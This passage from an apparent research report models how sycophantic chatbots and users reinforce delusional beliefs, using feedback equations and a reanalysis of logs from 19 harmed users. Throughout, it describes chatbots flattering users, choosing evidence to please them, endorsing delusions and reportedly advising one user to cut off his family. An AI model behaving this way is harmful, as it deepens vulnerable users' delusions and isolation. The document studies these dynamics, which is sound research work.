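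Their equation has separate terms for resistance, d, and input, b. *Behavior of Nonlinear Opinion Dynamics over Large Networks* (2026) also separates them and uses "damping factor" only for d. In the chat equation, a constant pull of strength f toward even odds raises d from 1 to 1+f, which lowers the gain from 2 to 2/(1+f). With f = 0.5, the high level drops from 87% to 74%. Once f reaches 1, the high level disappears and the user drifts toward even odds.

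Such a pull leaves the user undecided, unlike a large enough push. If the pull ends while the user still leans slightly toward the belief, conviction grows back to 87%. But while it lasts, a pull makes pushes more effective. With f = 0.5, removing the high level takes a steady push of −0.18, a third of what the same user would otherwise need. A friend's regular company may therefore help even if the friend never wins an argument, because it makes other people's arguments more likely to work.

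### Evidence as a push, with noise

The June 2026 model of Ghosh and colleagues, introduced earlier for its ceiling in the user's doubt, also includes a term for evidence. The chatbot searches the web and shows the user its sources, which changes the equation to

dH/dt = aH − r2·e^H + r1·e^(−H) − r2 + r1 − k_s·(μ + ε(t))

As before, H is the log-odds of the delusional view and a is the combined gain from echo and flattery. Of the new symbols, μ is the average authenticity of the sources, k_s is the weight the user gives them, and ε(t) is random variation of strength D. The user cannot observe μ directly, but the chatbot can change μ and D by choosing different sources.

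If μ is constant, the term −k_s·μ lowers H when μ and k_s are positive, but doesn't change the gain. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that strong, authentic evidence can overcome the feedback and restore the objective view.

Their equation lets us calculate how strong it has to be, which the paper does not do. For a user with no initial lean and r1 = r2 = 0.5, the delusional level disappears when k_s·μ exceeds 0.03 at a gain of 1.1, or 0.90 at a gain of 2. The equation puts no upper limit on μ, but a real source can't be more than completely authentic. If a user gives sources little weight, even completely authentic evidence cited by the chatbot may therefore not be enough to remove the delusional level.

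The paper also considers a negative k_s, for which more authentic evidence strengthens the delusion. For example, when Brooks's warnings went unanswered, ChatGPT explained the silence in a way that favored the delusion.

The random term turns a single path into a spread of outcomes. If V(H) is the landscape described earlier, in which stable levels are valleys, then in the long run the probability of finding the user at H is proportional to

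exp[−(V(H) + k_s·μ·H) / (D·k_s²)]

Valleys in the landscape are more likely places than ridges. The numerator contains the push, which tilts the landscape toward the objective side. The denominator measures the noise, which flattens the landscape when it is large. Doubling the weight on sources doubles the push but quadruples the denominator, because the user also reacts more to each source's random errors.

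Some of the paper's simulations set both D and k_s to 0.5, which makes the denominator 0.125. For an undecided user (μ = 0), the bottom of a valley is then only 1.1 times as likely as the ridge at a gain of 1.1, about 15 times as likely at 1.5, and about 26,000 times as likely at 2. Noise would hardly let a trap form at a gain of 1.1, but at a gain of 2 it would almost never move a user out of one.

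The long-run distribution can also be misleadingly hopeful, because on the scale of a human life, the valley in which the user starts matters far more than the long-run average. At a gain of 2, mildly authentic evidence (μ = 0.1) would eventually keep the user on the objective side about 85% of the time. But by a standard approximation for escape from a valley, a user who started on the delusional side would take more than 40,000 units of time, on average, to cross over. For comparison, without a chatbot the same user would lose most of any excess belief in one or two units.

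### Evidence chosen to please

Evidence stops being a push if the chatbot selects it to suit the user. Ghosh and colleagues represent this by setting μ = −bH, where b measures how strongly the choice of sources follows the user's belief. The surer the user, the more the sources favour the delusion. Substituting this into the evidence term gives

−k_s·μ = −k_s·(−bH) = k_s·b·H

This has the same form as the feedback term aH, so the two combine into (a + k_s·b)·H, and the chatbot's evidence adds k_s·b to the gain.

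With r1 = r2 = 0.5, the threshold is 1, and a user with a = 0.8 would drift back to even odds. If k_s = 0.5 and b = 0.6, the total gain is 1.1, and the user settles at 68% instead. Greater trust in sources (a higher k_s) now makes matters worse because it raises the gain. Even a user who ignores all flattery (a = 0) can be above the threshold if k_s·b exceeds 1.

This adds to the warning drawn from Chandra and colleagues' fact-selecting chatbot, but the equation overstates how freely a chatbot can choose, because it lets the supply of flattering sources grow with H without limit. The fact-selecting chatbot sometimes has nothing suitable to report, so μ = m − bH would be more realistic, with a positive m for the contrary facts that get through. That chatbot would both push the user toward the truth and raise the gain.

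Reversing the sign of b also lowers the gain. A chatbot that presented stronger counter-evidence as the user became surer would have this effect, giving a gain of a − k_s·b. A fixed list of debunking links would only shift the fixed point, even if it contained the same articles, because it would not respond to how sure the user was.

### Contact with other people

*Teacher Knows It Best* (Ghosh et al., July 2026) adds other people to the model. Each ordinary user in a network has the same chatbot feedback as before and is also drawn toward their contacts' views. A contact with conviction H_j adds J·(H_j − H_i) to the rate at which user i's conviction H_i changes, where J is the strength of the influence. A few well-connected people, whom the paper calls teachers, gather accurate information and ignore their contacts' views.

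To get from many users to one equation, Ghosh and colleagues replace each ordinary contact by the average ordinary user. The gap between the average user and the average contact is zero, so the influence of ordinary people on each other cancels out. Only the teachers' influence remains, and the effective gain becomes

a − J⟨k⟩ω

where ⟨k⟩ is the average number of contacts and ω is the share of connections that lead to teachers.

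The cancellation applies when everyone's beliefs move together. If one user's belief escalates while their friends' beliefs stay the same, the friends still lower that user's gain. With J = 0.1 and five friends who remain at even odds, the gain is lower by 0.5, even though none of the five is an expert. This reduction would disappear if all five were having the same conversation with the same chatbot, or if the user had replaced them with an online group of believers.

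Teachers reduce the gain only slightly in the main simulations, which use J = 0.1 and a network in which people have about six contacts on average. If a tenth of all connections led to teachers, the gain would fall by 0.06. Most of the teachers' effect comes from the push they add, J⟨k⟩ω·H_A, where H_A is the teachers' own log-odds. The paper assumes that H_A falls at a constant speed forever, so the push grows without limit and the crowd must eventually follow. Real teachers' log-odds would stop falling at some point, and a crowd with a high enough gain could then keep its existing belief.

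Ghosh and colleagues derive a formula for when the delusional level disappears. It matches their simulations on several kinds of network, but fails on networks where a person's contacts tend to know one another, as friends and relatives usually do. A second stable level also requires (a − J⟨k⟩ω)/(2√(r1·r2)) to be at least 1. The default values for the main simulations (a = 1, r1 = 0.8, r2 = 0.4) keep this ratio at or below 0.88, so those simulations have only one stable level. Without teachers, the average user would settle there, near 77%. Teachers lower this level gradually, with no sudden drop from one stable level to another.

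The paper also covers how to divide a limited budget, defined as ω multiplied by the speed at which teachers learn. According to its formula, a few fast-learning teachers do better than many slow ones if the teachers begin more deluded than the crowd's average at its tipping point, and the reverse is true if they begin less deluded. Both papers by Ghosh and colleagues use only theory and simulation, with no data on people, so nobody knows what value of J would suit a real family or workplace.

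The assumption that teachers never absorb anything from the people they help is also optimistic. *The Sycophancy Externality* (Konigsberg, 2026) extends the Bayesian model of Chandra and colleagues with a listener who talks to the user after the chat and treats the user as an ordinary honest source. Across 120,465 simulated runs, the user's distorted beliefs spread to the listener. Ten rounds of conversation with a user who had just talked to a fully sycophantic chatbot changed the listener's belief by about 10%.

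Users who knew that the chatbot might flatter them almost never became deluded, but they affected listeners 85% to 95% as much as unsuspecting users did. This is less alarming than it sounds because Konigsberg measures the difference from a listener whose friend had used an impartial chatbot, so the figure includes the effect of true information that the warned user never acquired and could not pass on. In the loop, a friend who moves toward the user's view, or who knows less than they otherwise would, is a weaker reference and exerts less pull on the user, even if the two meet as often as before.

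### Withdrawal from other people

If contact with others adds to the rate of fading, losing that contact lowers the rate. The following table uses the earlier linear example, with g_b = 0.7 and u = 0.2, and weakens the pull toward even odds from row to row. The chatbot's parameters stay the same.

| Pull from other people, f | L | Conviction settles at | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.70 | 1.1 | 75% |
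| 0.10 | 0.84 | 2.5 | 92% |
| 0.05 | 0.93 | 6.7 | 99.9% |
| 0 | 1.05 | no limit | – |

The first halving of contact raises confidence from 75% to 92%, and the second brings it close to certainty. Testing the chatbot alone would show no fault at any stage, because its response to a given message has not changed. Friedkin and Johnsen's general equation can describe such a process, since the outside conditions and their weight can change from one period to the next.

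Torres may be an example. According to Konigsberg, he cut ties with his family on the chatbot's advice. If so, the chatbot's replies would have both acted directly on his conviction and removed some of what restrained it.

A user's belief can also cause withdrawal, by leading them to avoid people who disagree. Suppose we add to −c + 2·tanh(c) a pull toward even odds with strength 1.5·e^(−c²), which is strong for an undecided user and almost gone for a convinced one. Near even odds the gain is 2/2.5, or 0.8, and small disturbances fade. If contact stayed steady and the pull kept its full strength, every user would return to even odds despite the chatbot's influence. Because withdrawal weakens the pull, there is a second stable level at 85%, which a user reaches after getting above 75% for any reason.

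None of the chat models described so far includes this process. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* mentions withdrawal from social circles as a common symptom outside its narrow question, and Ghosh and colleagues list it as future work.

In psychiatry, Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues (2026) predict a similar drift in *Playing with the dials of belief*. They describe a move toward "epistemic atomisation", in which a user and a chatbot build a private environment of belief that is no longer checked against the standards of a wider community. They suggest that social withdrawal may increase the risk of harm, and that clinicians may wish to encourage both social contact and outside verification of new beliefs. In the model, social contact acts as a pull and verification as a push, and the hysteresis example gives a reason to combine them.

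However, the order of events is uncertain. Morrin and colleagues report that many patients were isolated before their episodes, and point out that heavy chatbot use may be a sign of a delusion already developing. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, a clinical review, also suggests that loneliness and reduced human support may lead people to use chatbots more. A user who was already isolated would have had a high gain from the first message, while the gain would have risen during the conversation for one who withdrew later. Telling these cases apart requires a record of the user's contact with other people, which chat logs contain only if the user mentions it.

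## Estimating the parameters from conversation logs

A chat log records what both speakers wrote and in what order, but contains little about the user's life outside the chat. Once each message is scored, a modeller can use the log to estimate the self-influences and cross-influences.

### Scored conversations between couples

The psychologist John Gottman and the mathematician James Murray developed this approach with married couples. Observers scored each spouse's behaviour during a disagreement, and the researchers fitted a pair of coupled equations to the two series of scores. Gottman, Murray and their colleagues published the method in 1995 (Cook et al.), and *The mathematics of marriage* later described it at book length. A researcher can use a couple's fitted equations to simulate how they would behave under different conditions, then test the simulation with an experiment. The first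 results suggested that unstable marriages start with a mismatch between the husband's influence on the wife and hers on him.

A later analysis found much less influence of either kind. *Get Over It! A Multilevel Threshold Autoregressive Model for State-Dependent Affect Regulation* (De Haan-Rietdijk, Gottman and colleagues, 2014) used recordings of 129 newlywed couples, each having a 15-minute argument. Two observers had coded each spouse second by second, and averaging these codes over six-second intervals left 150 scores per person. The model was linear, except that self-influence could differ above and below a person's usual level.

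Husbands' self-influence averaged 0.61 when they were behaving more negatively than usual and 0.29 when more positively. For wives, the averages were 0.60 and 0.26. The average cross-influences were only 0.007 and 0.018, and neither differed reliably from zero. In about nine couples out of ten, the couple's own cross-influence estimates didn't differ reliably from zero either.

These averages put the loop gain L below 0.001, even during negative spells. Yet the spouses' usual levels were correlated (0.60), so friendly husbands tended to have friendly wives. A user and a chatbot could likewise both be effusive throughout a log while hardly influencing each other from one message to the next. The analysis covered only linear influence from one six-second interval to the next, so it could have missed slower effects.

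If the cross-influences stayed the same, slower fading would make the loop gain L more than three times as high when both spouses were being negative as when both were being positive. But most models of chats give each speaker a single self-influence for the whole conversation.

Diaz, Peluso and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the role of emotion and expertise in psychotherapy*, applied the couples' method to six sessions between an expert therapist and one client. The client's emotional expression varied more than the therapist's, but the model's parameters remained stable from session to session. This gives mild support for describing a long series of chats with constant parameters, though it comes from a single pair.

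### The chat logs

The most detailed estimates for chatbots come from 19 people whose chatbot use had gone badly. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected their logs for *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* through a survey that ran from September 2025 to January 2026 and through the Human Line Project, a support group for people emotionally harmed by AI. They left out eight logs in languages other than English, logs that were hard to parse, and logs without signs of delusion. The sample therefore can't show how the loop behaves in ordinary users.

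The logs contain 4,761 conversations, with a median length of 14 messages and a maximum of 5,067. One person supplied 31% of all the messages and two people supplied 48%. The smallest log has 125 messages. Among messages for which the chatbot is identified, 81% involve OpenAI's GPT-4o.

A log's contents also depend on its format. ChatGPT's export files record the time of each message and the model version, whereas a PDF usually preserves only the text. The export is a branching tree, because a user can edit an earlier message or ask for a different reply. Moore and colleagues kept one branch of each tree and omitted hidden messages, such as instructions and the results of background searches, although these can influence the reply the user sees.

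### Labelling the messages

The team used a language model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, to label the 390,000 messages because there were too many for people to read several times. The model read each message together with the three before it and scored, from 0 to 10, how clearly the message matched a written definition. For most definitions, a score of seven or more counted as a match.

The relevant label, endorsement of a delusion, applies to a message that expresses apparent belief in something physically or logically impossible, or extremely implausible. It excludes fiction, jokes, hypothetical remarks and common beliefs such as astrology. One example in the definition is a chatbot telling a user, "You birthed the age of conscious emergence."

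Mehta and colleagues compare the labels with the majority judgment of three human raters. Precision is the share of the endorsements labelled by the model that the raters accepted, and recall is the share of the raters' endorsements that the model also labelled.

| Messages | Precision | Recall | Agreement among raters (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| Chatbot | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.60 |

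Kappa is 0 when raters agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. The raters agreed only moderately, which limits how accurate any automatic label could be. If the labels' precision on user messages held throughout the logs, about 9,000 of the 27,677 user messages labelled as endorsements would not be endorsements, but the fitted model treats every label as correct.

Endorsements make up 15.3% of the users' messages and 28.6% of the chatbots'. These percentages measure how often endorsements occur, not the level of conviction. A user who is certain of a delusion may still send dozens of messages that ask for a shorter draft or say thank you, and none of them would count as an endorsement. Mild and extravagant endorsements also count the same.

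### Turning labels into influence

The simplest way to measure influence, comparing what follows different messages, does not separate the user's influence on the chatbot from the effect of the chatbot's own earlier messages. Moore and colleagues find, for example, that after a user expresses romantic interest, the chatbot is 7.4 times as likely to express it within the next three messages. If the two had already been exchanging declarations of love for an hour, the chatbot's earlier messages would account for part of that increase.

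Mehta and colleagues separate the four paths by giving each its own running total of recent endorsements, z. Before each message by the affected speaker, the total changes as follows:

z(t) = e^(−λ)·(z(t−1) + impulse)

The impulse is the number of new endorsements along that path since the affected speaker last wrote. The total fades at rate λ, once per message by the affected speaker, and returns to zero when a new conversation begins.

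On the path from chatbot to user, e^(−λ) is about 0.42. A single delusional reply therefore adds 0.42 to the total before the user's next message, 0.18 before the one after, and 0.08 before the third. The model multiplies these numbers by a strength, β, and adds them to the log-odds that the user's message endorses a delusion:

log-odds(user endorses) = α_u + β_bu·z_bu + β_uu·z_uu

log-odds(chatbot endorses) = α_b + β_ub·z_ub + β_bb·z_bb

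In each pair of subscripts, the first letter is the speaker who exerts the influence and the second is the speaker who receives it. The constant α is the speaker's baseline log-odds of an endorsement, when nobody has endorsed anything yet. A logistic link converts the log-odds to a probability between 0 and 1.

Each person in the data has six parameters of their own: four strengths and two baselines. The model assumes that each parameter follows a bell curve across people and estimates the curve's mean and standard deviation, so the estimates for people with short logs also draw on data from everyone else. The four fading rates are the same for everyone. Together with the six means and six standard deviations, they make 16 parameters for the whole sample.

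### Do the chatbots only echo?

A sceptic could accept every transcript as accurate and still deny that there is a loop. On this view, the user's delusion develops independently of the chatbot, which repeats it, much as radio and television have supplied the content of earlier delusions without necessarily causing them.

To test whether the chatbots influence users or only echo them, Mehta and colleagues remove the path from chatbot to user and fit the model again. The smaller model can still explain a run of endorsements by a user from that user's earlier ones. If the chatbots were only echoing, adding their messages back should hardly improve the predictions.

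The full model fits far better than the one with the path removed. Twice the difference in log-likelihood, the usual measure for such a comparison, is 2,988. The path adds three parameters (a mean strength, its spread across people and a fading rate), so chance alone would produce a value above 7.8 only 5% of the time.

The size of this number partly reflects the amount of data. Averaged over about 181,000 user messages, the full model gives each actual label a probability about 0.8% higher than the smaller model does. This is strong evidence that chatbots' messages help to predict what users write next, though they improve the prediction of any one message only slightly. It does not establish that chatbots' messages influence users, because something outside the log that affects both speakers could produce the same pattern.

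### Strengths and half-lives

The next table gives the average estimates, with half-lives counted in messages by the affected speaker. The last two columns, calculated here from the published estimates, show how much one endorsement adds to the log-odds of the affected speaker's next message and of all later messages together.

| Path | Strength β | Half-life | Effect on next message | Summed effect |
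|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0.92 |
| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 1.25 | 1.61 |
| User to self | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.76 | 3.02 |
| Chatbot to self | 1.25 | 2.52 | 0.95 | 3.95 |

The summed effect is β·(e^(−λ) + e^(−2λ) + e^(−3λ) + …), which equals β/(e^λ − 1). The paper gives the fading rate for the chatbot's self-influence as 0.27, which would make the summed effect 4.03. The half-life of 2.52 implies a more precise rate of about 0.275, which makes the summed effect 3.95.

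Comparing the two speakers by strength alone is misleading. The user's strength is 4.5 times the chatbot's, but influence fades once before it reaches the next message, and the user's fades faster. The ratio of their influence is 2.4 at the next message and less than 1.8 over all later messages.

With no earlier endorsements, an average chatbot endorses a delusion in about 7% of its replies, and an average user does so in just under 5% of their messages. One endorsement by the user raises the chatbot's probability to 21% for its next reply, while one by the chatbot raises the user's to 8%. By the third message, the chatbot's effect on the user is larger than the user's effect on the chatbot.

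Both influences also vary considerably across people. The standard deviation is 0.62 for the strength of the chatbot's influence and 2.39 for the user's, or 50% and 42% of their respective averages. Mehta and colleagues remark on how little the chatbot's influence varies, but given these percentages, there is no reason to think that users are unusually alike in how they respond to a chatbot. Neither percentage is precise, because the sample included only 19 people.

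### The chatbot's influence on itself

To see which path mattered most, Mehta and colleagues calculate how much each one added to the log-odds at every message in the logs.

| Path | Average contribution | Share of messages above 0.5 | Share of messages above 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot to user | 0.38 | 30% | 0.8% |
| User to chatbot | 0.24 | 13% | 3.2% |
| User to self | 0.39 | 28% | 2.8% |
| Chatbot to self | 1.09 | 47% | 26% |

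On average, a chatbot's earlier endorsements of delusions roughly tripled the odds that its next message would contain another. In about a quarter of chatbot messages, they multiplied the odds by more than seven. The user's influence on the chatbot was strong but had the smallest average effect, because users endorsed delusions less often and the effect was short-lived.

The chatbot's self-influence also stays high for longer than the other three influences. If it is above average at one message, it tends to be above average up to 17 chatbot messages later. The figure is 10 messages for the user's self-influence, 9 for the chatbot's influence on the user and 4 for the user's influence on the chatbot.

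Multiplying each summed effect by how often the influencing speaker endorses a delusion gives a rough check on these averages. The results are 1.13 for the chatbot's self-influence, 0.46 for the user's self-influence, 0.25 for the user's influence on the chatbot and 0.26 for the chatbot's influence on the user. The last figure is too low, partly because the chatbots sent about 16% more messages than the users.

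Mehta and colleagues compare the chatbot to a flywheel that keeps turning after the user sets it in motion. They see sycophancy as a combination of the two cross-influences, and conclude that public discussion has paid too little attention to chatbots' consistency with their own earlier replies.

The user's influence on the chatbot is harder to separate from the chatbot's self-influence than the estimates make it appear. A user who types "go on" endorses nothing, so if the chatbot continues with the delusion, the model attributes this to the chatbot's self-influence. But a sycophantic chatbot might continue because the user seems to want it to, which is also why it agreed in the first place.

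### The loop gain in these conversations

Mehta and colleagues do not report a loop gain, but their estimates are enough to approximate one. The calculations from here to the end of the discussion of above-average pairs are not in their paper. These calculations replace each yes-or-no label with its probability and assume that each speaker sends one message per turn.

The second assumption introduces little error. If the chatbot writes 16% more messages than the user, its influence on the user grows by 16%, but each of its messages follows correspondingly fewer user messages, so the two changes cancel in the product of the cross-influences.

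The summed effects are in log-odds, and a small change in log-odds changes a probability p by p(1−p) times as much. If q_u and q_b stand for p(1−p) for the user and the chatbot, then

L = (0.92·q_u)·(1.61·q_b) / ((1 − 3.02·q_u)·(1 − 3.95·q_b))

This has the same form as the earlier definition, but it sums effects over all later turns, while the earlier equations carried influence over one turn at a time. The threshold is still L = 1, as long as both fading rates are positive.

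The gain now depends on how often each speaker endorses the delusion. It is small when endorsements are rare or when nearly every message is one, because p(1−p) is close to zero in both cases.

At a fixed point, the average pair's probabilities satisfy

p_u = logistic(−2.98 + 0.92·p_b + 3.02·p_u)

p_b = logistic(−2.57 + 1.61·p_u + 3.95·p_b)

Here "logistic" converts log-odds to a probability, and −2.98 and −2.57 are the average baselines. The equations' only solution is 6% for the user and 12% for the chatbot. At this fixed point, q_u is 0.060 and q_b is 0.106, so L is 0.02, and the mutual loop adds almost nothing for an average pair near it.

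At the rates observed in the logs, 15.3% and 28.6%, q_u is 0.130 and q_b is 0.204:

| Quantity | At the average pair's fixed point | At the observed rates |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot's influence on the user | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| User's influence on the chatbot | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| User's self-influence | 0.18 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot's self-influence | 0.42 | 0.81 |
| Loop gain L | 0.02 | 0.33 |

With an L of 0.33, the mutual loop amplifies a steady push by a factor of about 1.5. The chatbot's self-influence of 0.81 would amplify a push on the chatbot by a factor of about five even if the user never reacted. On these estimates, the exchange between the user and the chatbot matters less than how long the chatbot stays on a subject.

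The figure of 0.33 is uncertain because the 95% confidence interval for the strength of the chatbot's self-influence runs from 1.05 to 1.44, and the ends of that interval give L values of 0.2 and 0.9. As the chatbot's self-influence approaches 1, its rate of fading approaches zero, so a small error in estimating self-influence has a large effect on L.

The observed rates are also averages over calm and delusional conversations, and may not match the rates in any single conversation. They are more than twice the rates at the average pair's fixed point. Two people supplied almost half the messages, so heavy users have a large effect on the averages. Differences between people also raise the observed rates because, when baselines are low, a pair with above-average parameters raises the average number of endorsements more than a pair with below-average parameters lowers it.

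### When one speaker can have two stable levels

The chatbot's self-influence is so strong that it might keep a delusion going alone. For a single speaker, the fixed points are the solutions of

p = logistic(α + S·p)

where S is the summed effect of the speaker's messages on itself. The right side, plotted against p, is an S-shaped curve. As before, two stable levels require an unstable one between them, where the slope of the curve is above 1. The slope is S·p(1−p). Since p(1−p) is never more than one quarter, the slope can exceed 1 only if S exceeds 4.

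The average user's S is 3.02, well below the limit of 4. The average chatbot's S is 3.95, but the confidence interval for its strength alone gives a range of 3.3 to 4.6, so it could be above or below the limit. In the fitted model, the chatbot's S is above the limit in just under half of the pairs.

S must exceed 4 for the chatbot to have two stable levels, and the baseline must also be in the right range. With the average baseline and a user who never endorses anything, it has two only if S is between about 4.9 and 5.9. The chatbot always returns to a low level if S is below that range, and would drift to a high level without any encouragement if S is above it.

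A user who endorses the delusion raises the chatbot's log-odds and changes this range. The two speakers can also reinforce each other, so a pair can have two stable levels even when neither speaker could alone.

### Pairs somewhat above the average

For the next table, we raise all six of a pair's own parameters (the four strengths and two baselines) by the same fraction of a standard deviation and leave the fading rates unchanged.

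| Pair | Stable levels (user, chatbot) | L at those levels |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 6%, 12% | 0.02 |
| All six a quarter of a standard deviation higher | 11%, 24% | 0.22 |
| | or 32%, 87% | 0.31 |
| All six half a standard deviation higher | 86%, 98% | 0.01 |

An increase of a quarter of a standard deviation creates a second stable level, at which the chatbot endorses the delusion in most of its replies and the user endorses it in about a third of their messages. An unstable fixed point lies between the two stable levels, at 43% for the chatbot and 14% for the user. A user and chatbot starting a new conversation would normally settle at the lower level, but a chance run of endorsements could carry them past the unstable point.

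At half a standard deviation, the low level has disappeared, and the pair can settle only near 86% and 98%. The loop gain there is only 0.01, because the rates are already so high that another endorsement can barely raise the probability. A researcher who measured the gain only after a pair had reached this level would find almost no mutual influence, even though the pair could not have settled anywhere else.

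An increase of this size isn't extreme. If the six parameters vary independently, as the fitted model assumes, their average deviation would be at least half a standard deviation in about 11% of pairs. Some of those pairs would keep the low level, because the outcome depends on which parameters are high. The standard deviations come from 19 people who had all been through a delusional episode, so the 11% doesn't apply to chatbot users in general.

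Reaching the high level takes many exchanges. In the averaged equations, for a pair half a standard deviation above average, the user starts each new conversation at about 8% and the chatbot at about 11%. After seven exchanges, the median length of a conversation in these logs, they have reached only 13% and 22%. The chatbot passes 50% at about the 19th exchange and the user at about the 32nd. If influence really returned to zero with every new conversation, people who kept their chats short would rarely get near the high level, whatever their parameters.

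The ceiling in this model comes partly from labelling each message as either endorsing a delusion or not. The probability of endorsement cannot exceed 100%, even if each endorsement is more extravagant than the last. A user with an 86% probability of endorsement could grow more convinced every day without the labels changing. The fixed points describe how often the user and chatbot endorse a delusion, but we cannot tell from these labels where the user's conviction levels off.

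### What a log can identify

Estimating conviction itself would require a direct measure, such as asking users at intervals how sure they are. Scoring how strongly each chatbot reply validates the user would match the validation term in the equations more closely than yes-or-no labels do. Moore and colleagues already label several kinds of validating reply, including praise, explaining away contrary evidence and attributing great significance to the user's ideas. The last of these alone appears in 37.5% of chatbot messages.

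Some parameters cannot be estimated separately, however accurately the messages are scored. When other people pull the user's belief toward their own, the user's equation contains only the difference s_u − f, where f is the strength of the pull. A less stubborn user with no such pull can therefore produce the same log as a more stubborn user whose friends keep objecting. The constant term has the same problem because it combines the steady push u with the pull's contribution, f·r.

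The Bayesian model has a similar gap. Its parameter π is the probability that the chatbot chooses its reply to please the user, but an agreeable reply may also be honest, so estimating π requires knowing what the chatbot would have written to someone with the opposite opinion.

For each parameter of the earlier models, the table below lists the part of a log that carries information about it and the other records needed to estimate it.

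| Parameter | What in a log identifies it | What else must be recorded |
|---|---|---|
| User's self-influence, s_u | How well the user's earlier messages predict the next one, for given chatbot replies | Direct ratings of conviction; the time between messages |
| Chatbot's influence on the user, g_u | How the user's next message differs after stronger and weaker validation, for a given user history | Ratings of conviction before and after replies; events that affect both speakers |
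| Chatbot's self-influence, s_b | How well the chatbot's earlier replies predict the next one, for given user messages | Model version, stored memories, hidden messages |
| User's influence on the chatbot, g_b | How validation changes when the user writes with more or less certainty | Graded validation scores; replies that the user discarded and regenerated |
| Constant push on the user, u | The user's baseline when neither speaker has recently endorsed the belief | Evidence seen elsewhere, mood, sleep, drug use |
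| Constant push on the chatbot, w | Validation given to users who express no conviction | The chatbot's instructions and settings |
| Fading of influence, λ | How quickly the effect of one message weakens over later messages | Clock time; what carries over between conversations |
| Pull from other people, f, and its reference level, r | Nothing, unless the user mentions other people | A diary of contacts and what those people believe |
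| Ceilings on conviction and validation | How responses flatten at high levels | Graded scales that do not stop at "endorses" |
| Probability of a pleasing reply, π | How closely replies follow the user's stated opinion | The chatbot's replies to the same question from someone who holds the opposite opinion |

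## Errors in the estimates, and experiments that test each half of the loop

The estimates from chat logs describe which kinds of message tend to follow which. They measure influence only if several assumptions hold, but when one fails, we can often work out the direction of the error. Experiments avoid some of these problems because the researcher decides what one speaker says.

### What Granger causality shows

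Mehta and colleagues removed the path from chatbot to user and found that the model fitted worse. This is a test for Granger causality, which the economist Clive Granger proposed in 1969. One series Granger-causes a second if past values of the first improve predictions of the second beyond those made from the second's own past values. In the 19 logs, the chatbots' endorsements of delusions Granger-cause the users' endorsements.

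The term "Granger causality" is misleading because the test concerns only prediction. A falling barometer Granger-causes rain, but holding up the needle would not prevent the rain, because the weather drives both. In a chat, the common cause might be a manic episode that worsens over several days and changes both what the user believes and what the user asks the chatbot to write. It could also be the topic, since both speakers may endorse the user's theory while discussing it but not while discussing dinner.

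An example calculated for this report shows how large the error can be. Suppose that neither speaker influences the other or carries anything over from its own earlier messages. Both follow a drifting topic that keeps 90% of its value from one turn to the next, and each speaker's score is the topic's value plus independent noise with the same variance as the topic. A researcher who fits the two linear equations to a long log will estimate all four influences at 0.3, which gives a loop gain L of 0.18. If the noise variance is a quarter as large, the estimates rise to 0.4 and L to 0.44. More data would make these estimates more precise without bringing them closer to the true values, which are all zero.

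Mehta and colleagues give each person a separate baseline, which removes stable differences between people. But each person's baseline is the same in all their conversations, so endorsements will cluster in some conversations simply because of the topic. The paths that fade slowly will absorb much of this clustering. This probably raises L and all four estimates, especially the self-influences. A separate baseline for each conversation would remove part of the bias, but not the part caused by changes in topic or mood within a conversation.

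The test can also miss real influence. Mehta and colleagues call dependence over time a necessary condition for a causal effect, but researchers can detect it in a log only if the chatbot's behaviour varies. A chatbot that praised every message equally might keep a user's conviction high for months, and comparing messages would not reveal the effect.

### Errors in the labels

Random labelling errors would make influence look smaller than it is. If the precision and recall that Mehta and colleagues measured against human raters hold throughout the logs, 67% of the user messages labelled as endorsements really are endorsements, as are about 3% of the unlabelled messages. The measured difference between what chatbots write after labelled and unlabelled messages is therefore 64% of the true difference. Errors in the labels on the chatbots' replies reduce it further, to about 46%. By the same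 calculation, which is not in their paper, the chatbot's apparent effect on the user is about 51% of the true effect.

However, the errors may not be random, because the labelling model read each message together with the three before it. If the chatbot had just called the user a prophet, the model would be more likely to label an ambiguous "yes, exactly" from the user as an endorsement. The chatbot would then appear to have influenced the user even if it hadn't. Researchers could measure this bias by relabelling a sample of messages with the preceding ones hidden or replaced.

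Yes-or-no labels also discard information about degree. Keough (2026), in *The Granularity Gap*, scored 8,830 replies from Google's Gemini models for sycophancy on a scale from 1 to 5. The model that assigned the scores also judged whether each reply refused or complied, and that judgment explained only 29% of the variance in the scores. The human check on the scores was weak, since the five raters were Keough, three members of his family and one other person from his circle. The 29% also doesn't carry over directly to the chat-log label, which concerns belief in a delusion rather than refusal. But a chatbot can be reserved or effusive when it endorses a delusion, just as it can when it complies with a request.

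The larger problem with the user's estimates is that endorsements do not measure conviction. Conviction probably lasts through messages that endorse nothing, which makes the estimates of self-influence and L too low. The estimate of the chatbot's influence could be too high, because people adopt a conversation partner's phrases without believing them. A user who writes "the awakening" after the chatbot has used the phrase may be polite, playful or convinced.

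### The sample and the missing records

The estimates are probably too high for chatbot users in general, because they are based on people who had come to harm, a group that over-represents pairs in which influence was strong.

It may also favour conversations that went badly by chance. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) took chat histories from 18 people who reported psychological harm and asked several models for new replies. GPT-4o had produced most of the original conversations, but when the researchers ran it again on the same histories, it showed delusional and sycophantic behaviour much less often than in the original replies. They expected this because they had selected harmful conversations, and a process with some randomness tends to give milder results when its worst outcomes are repeated. The original service may also have used hidden instructions, memory or a slightly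 different version of GPT-4o, so chance may not explain the whole difference.

Resetting all influence to zero at the start of each conversation has the opposite effect on L. If the chatbot's or the user's memory carries the delusion into a new chat, the first endorsements in that chat have no recorded cause. The fitted model then attributes them to a higher baseline and underestimates how long influence lasts.

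We can estimate only the difference s_u − f from a log. If the user has a sceptical friend who never appears in the log, the estimate of the user's self-influence will therefore be too low to use in predicting what would happen if the friend stopped calling.

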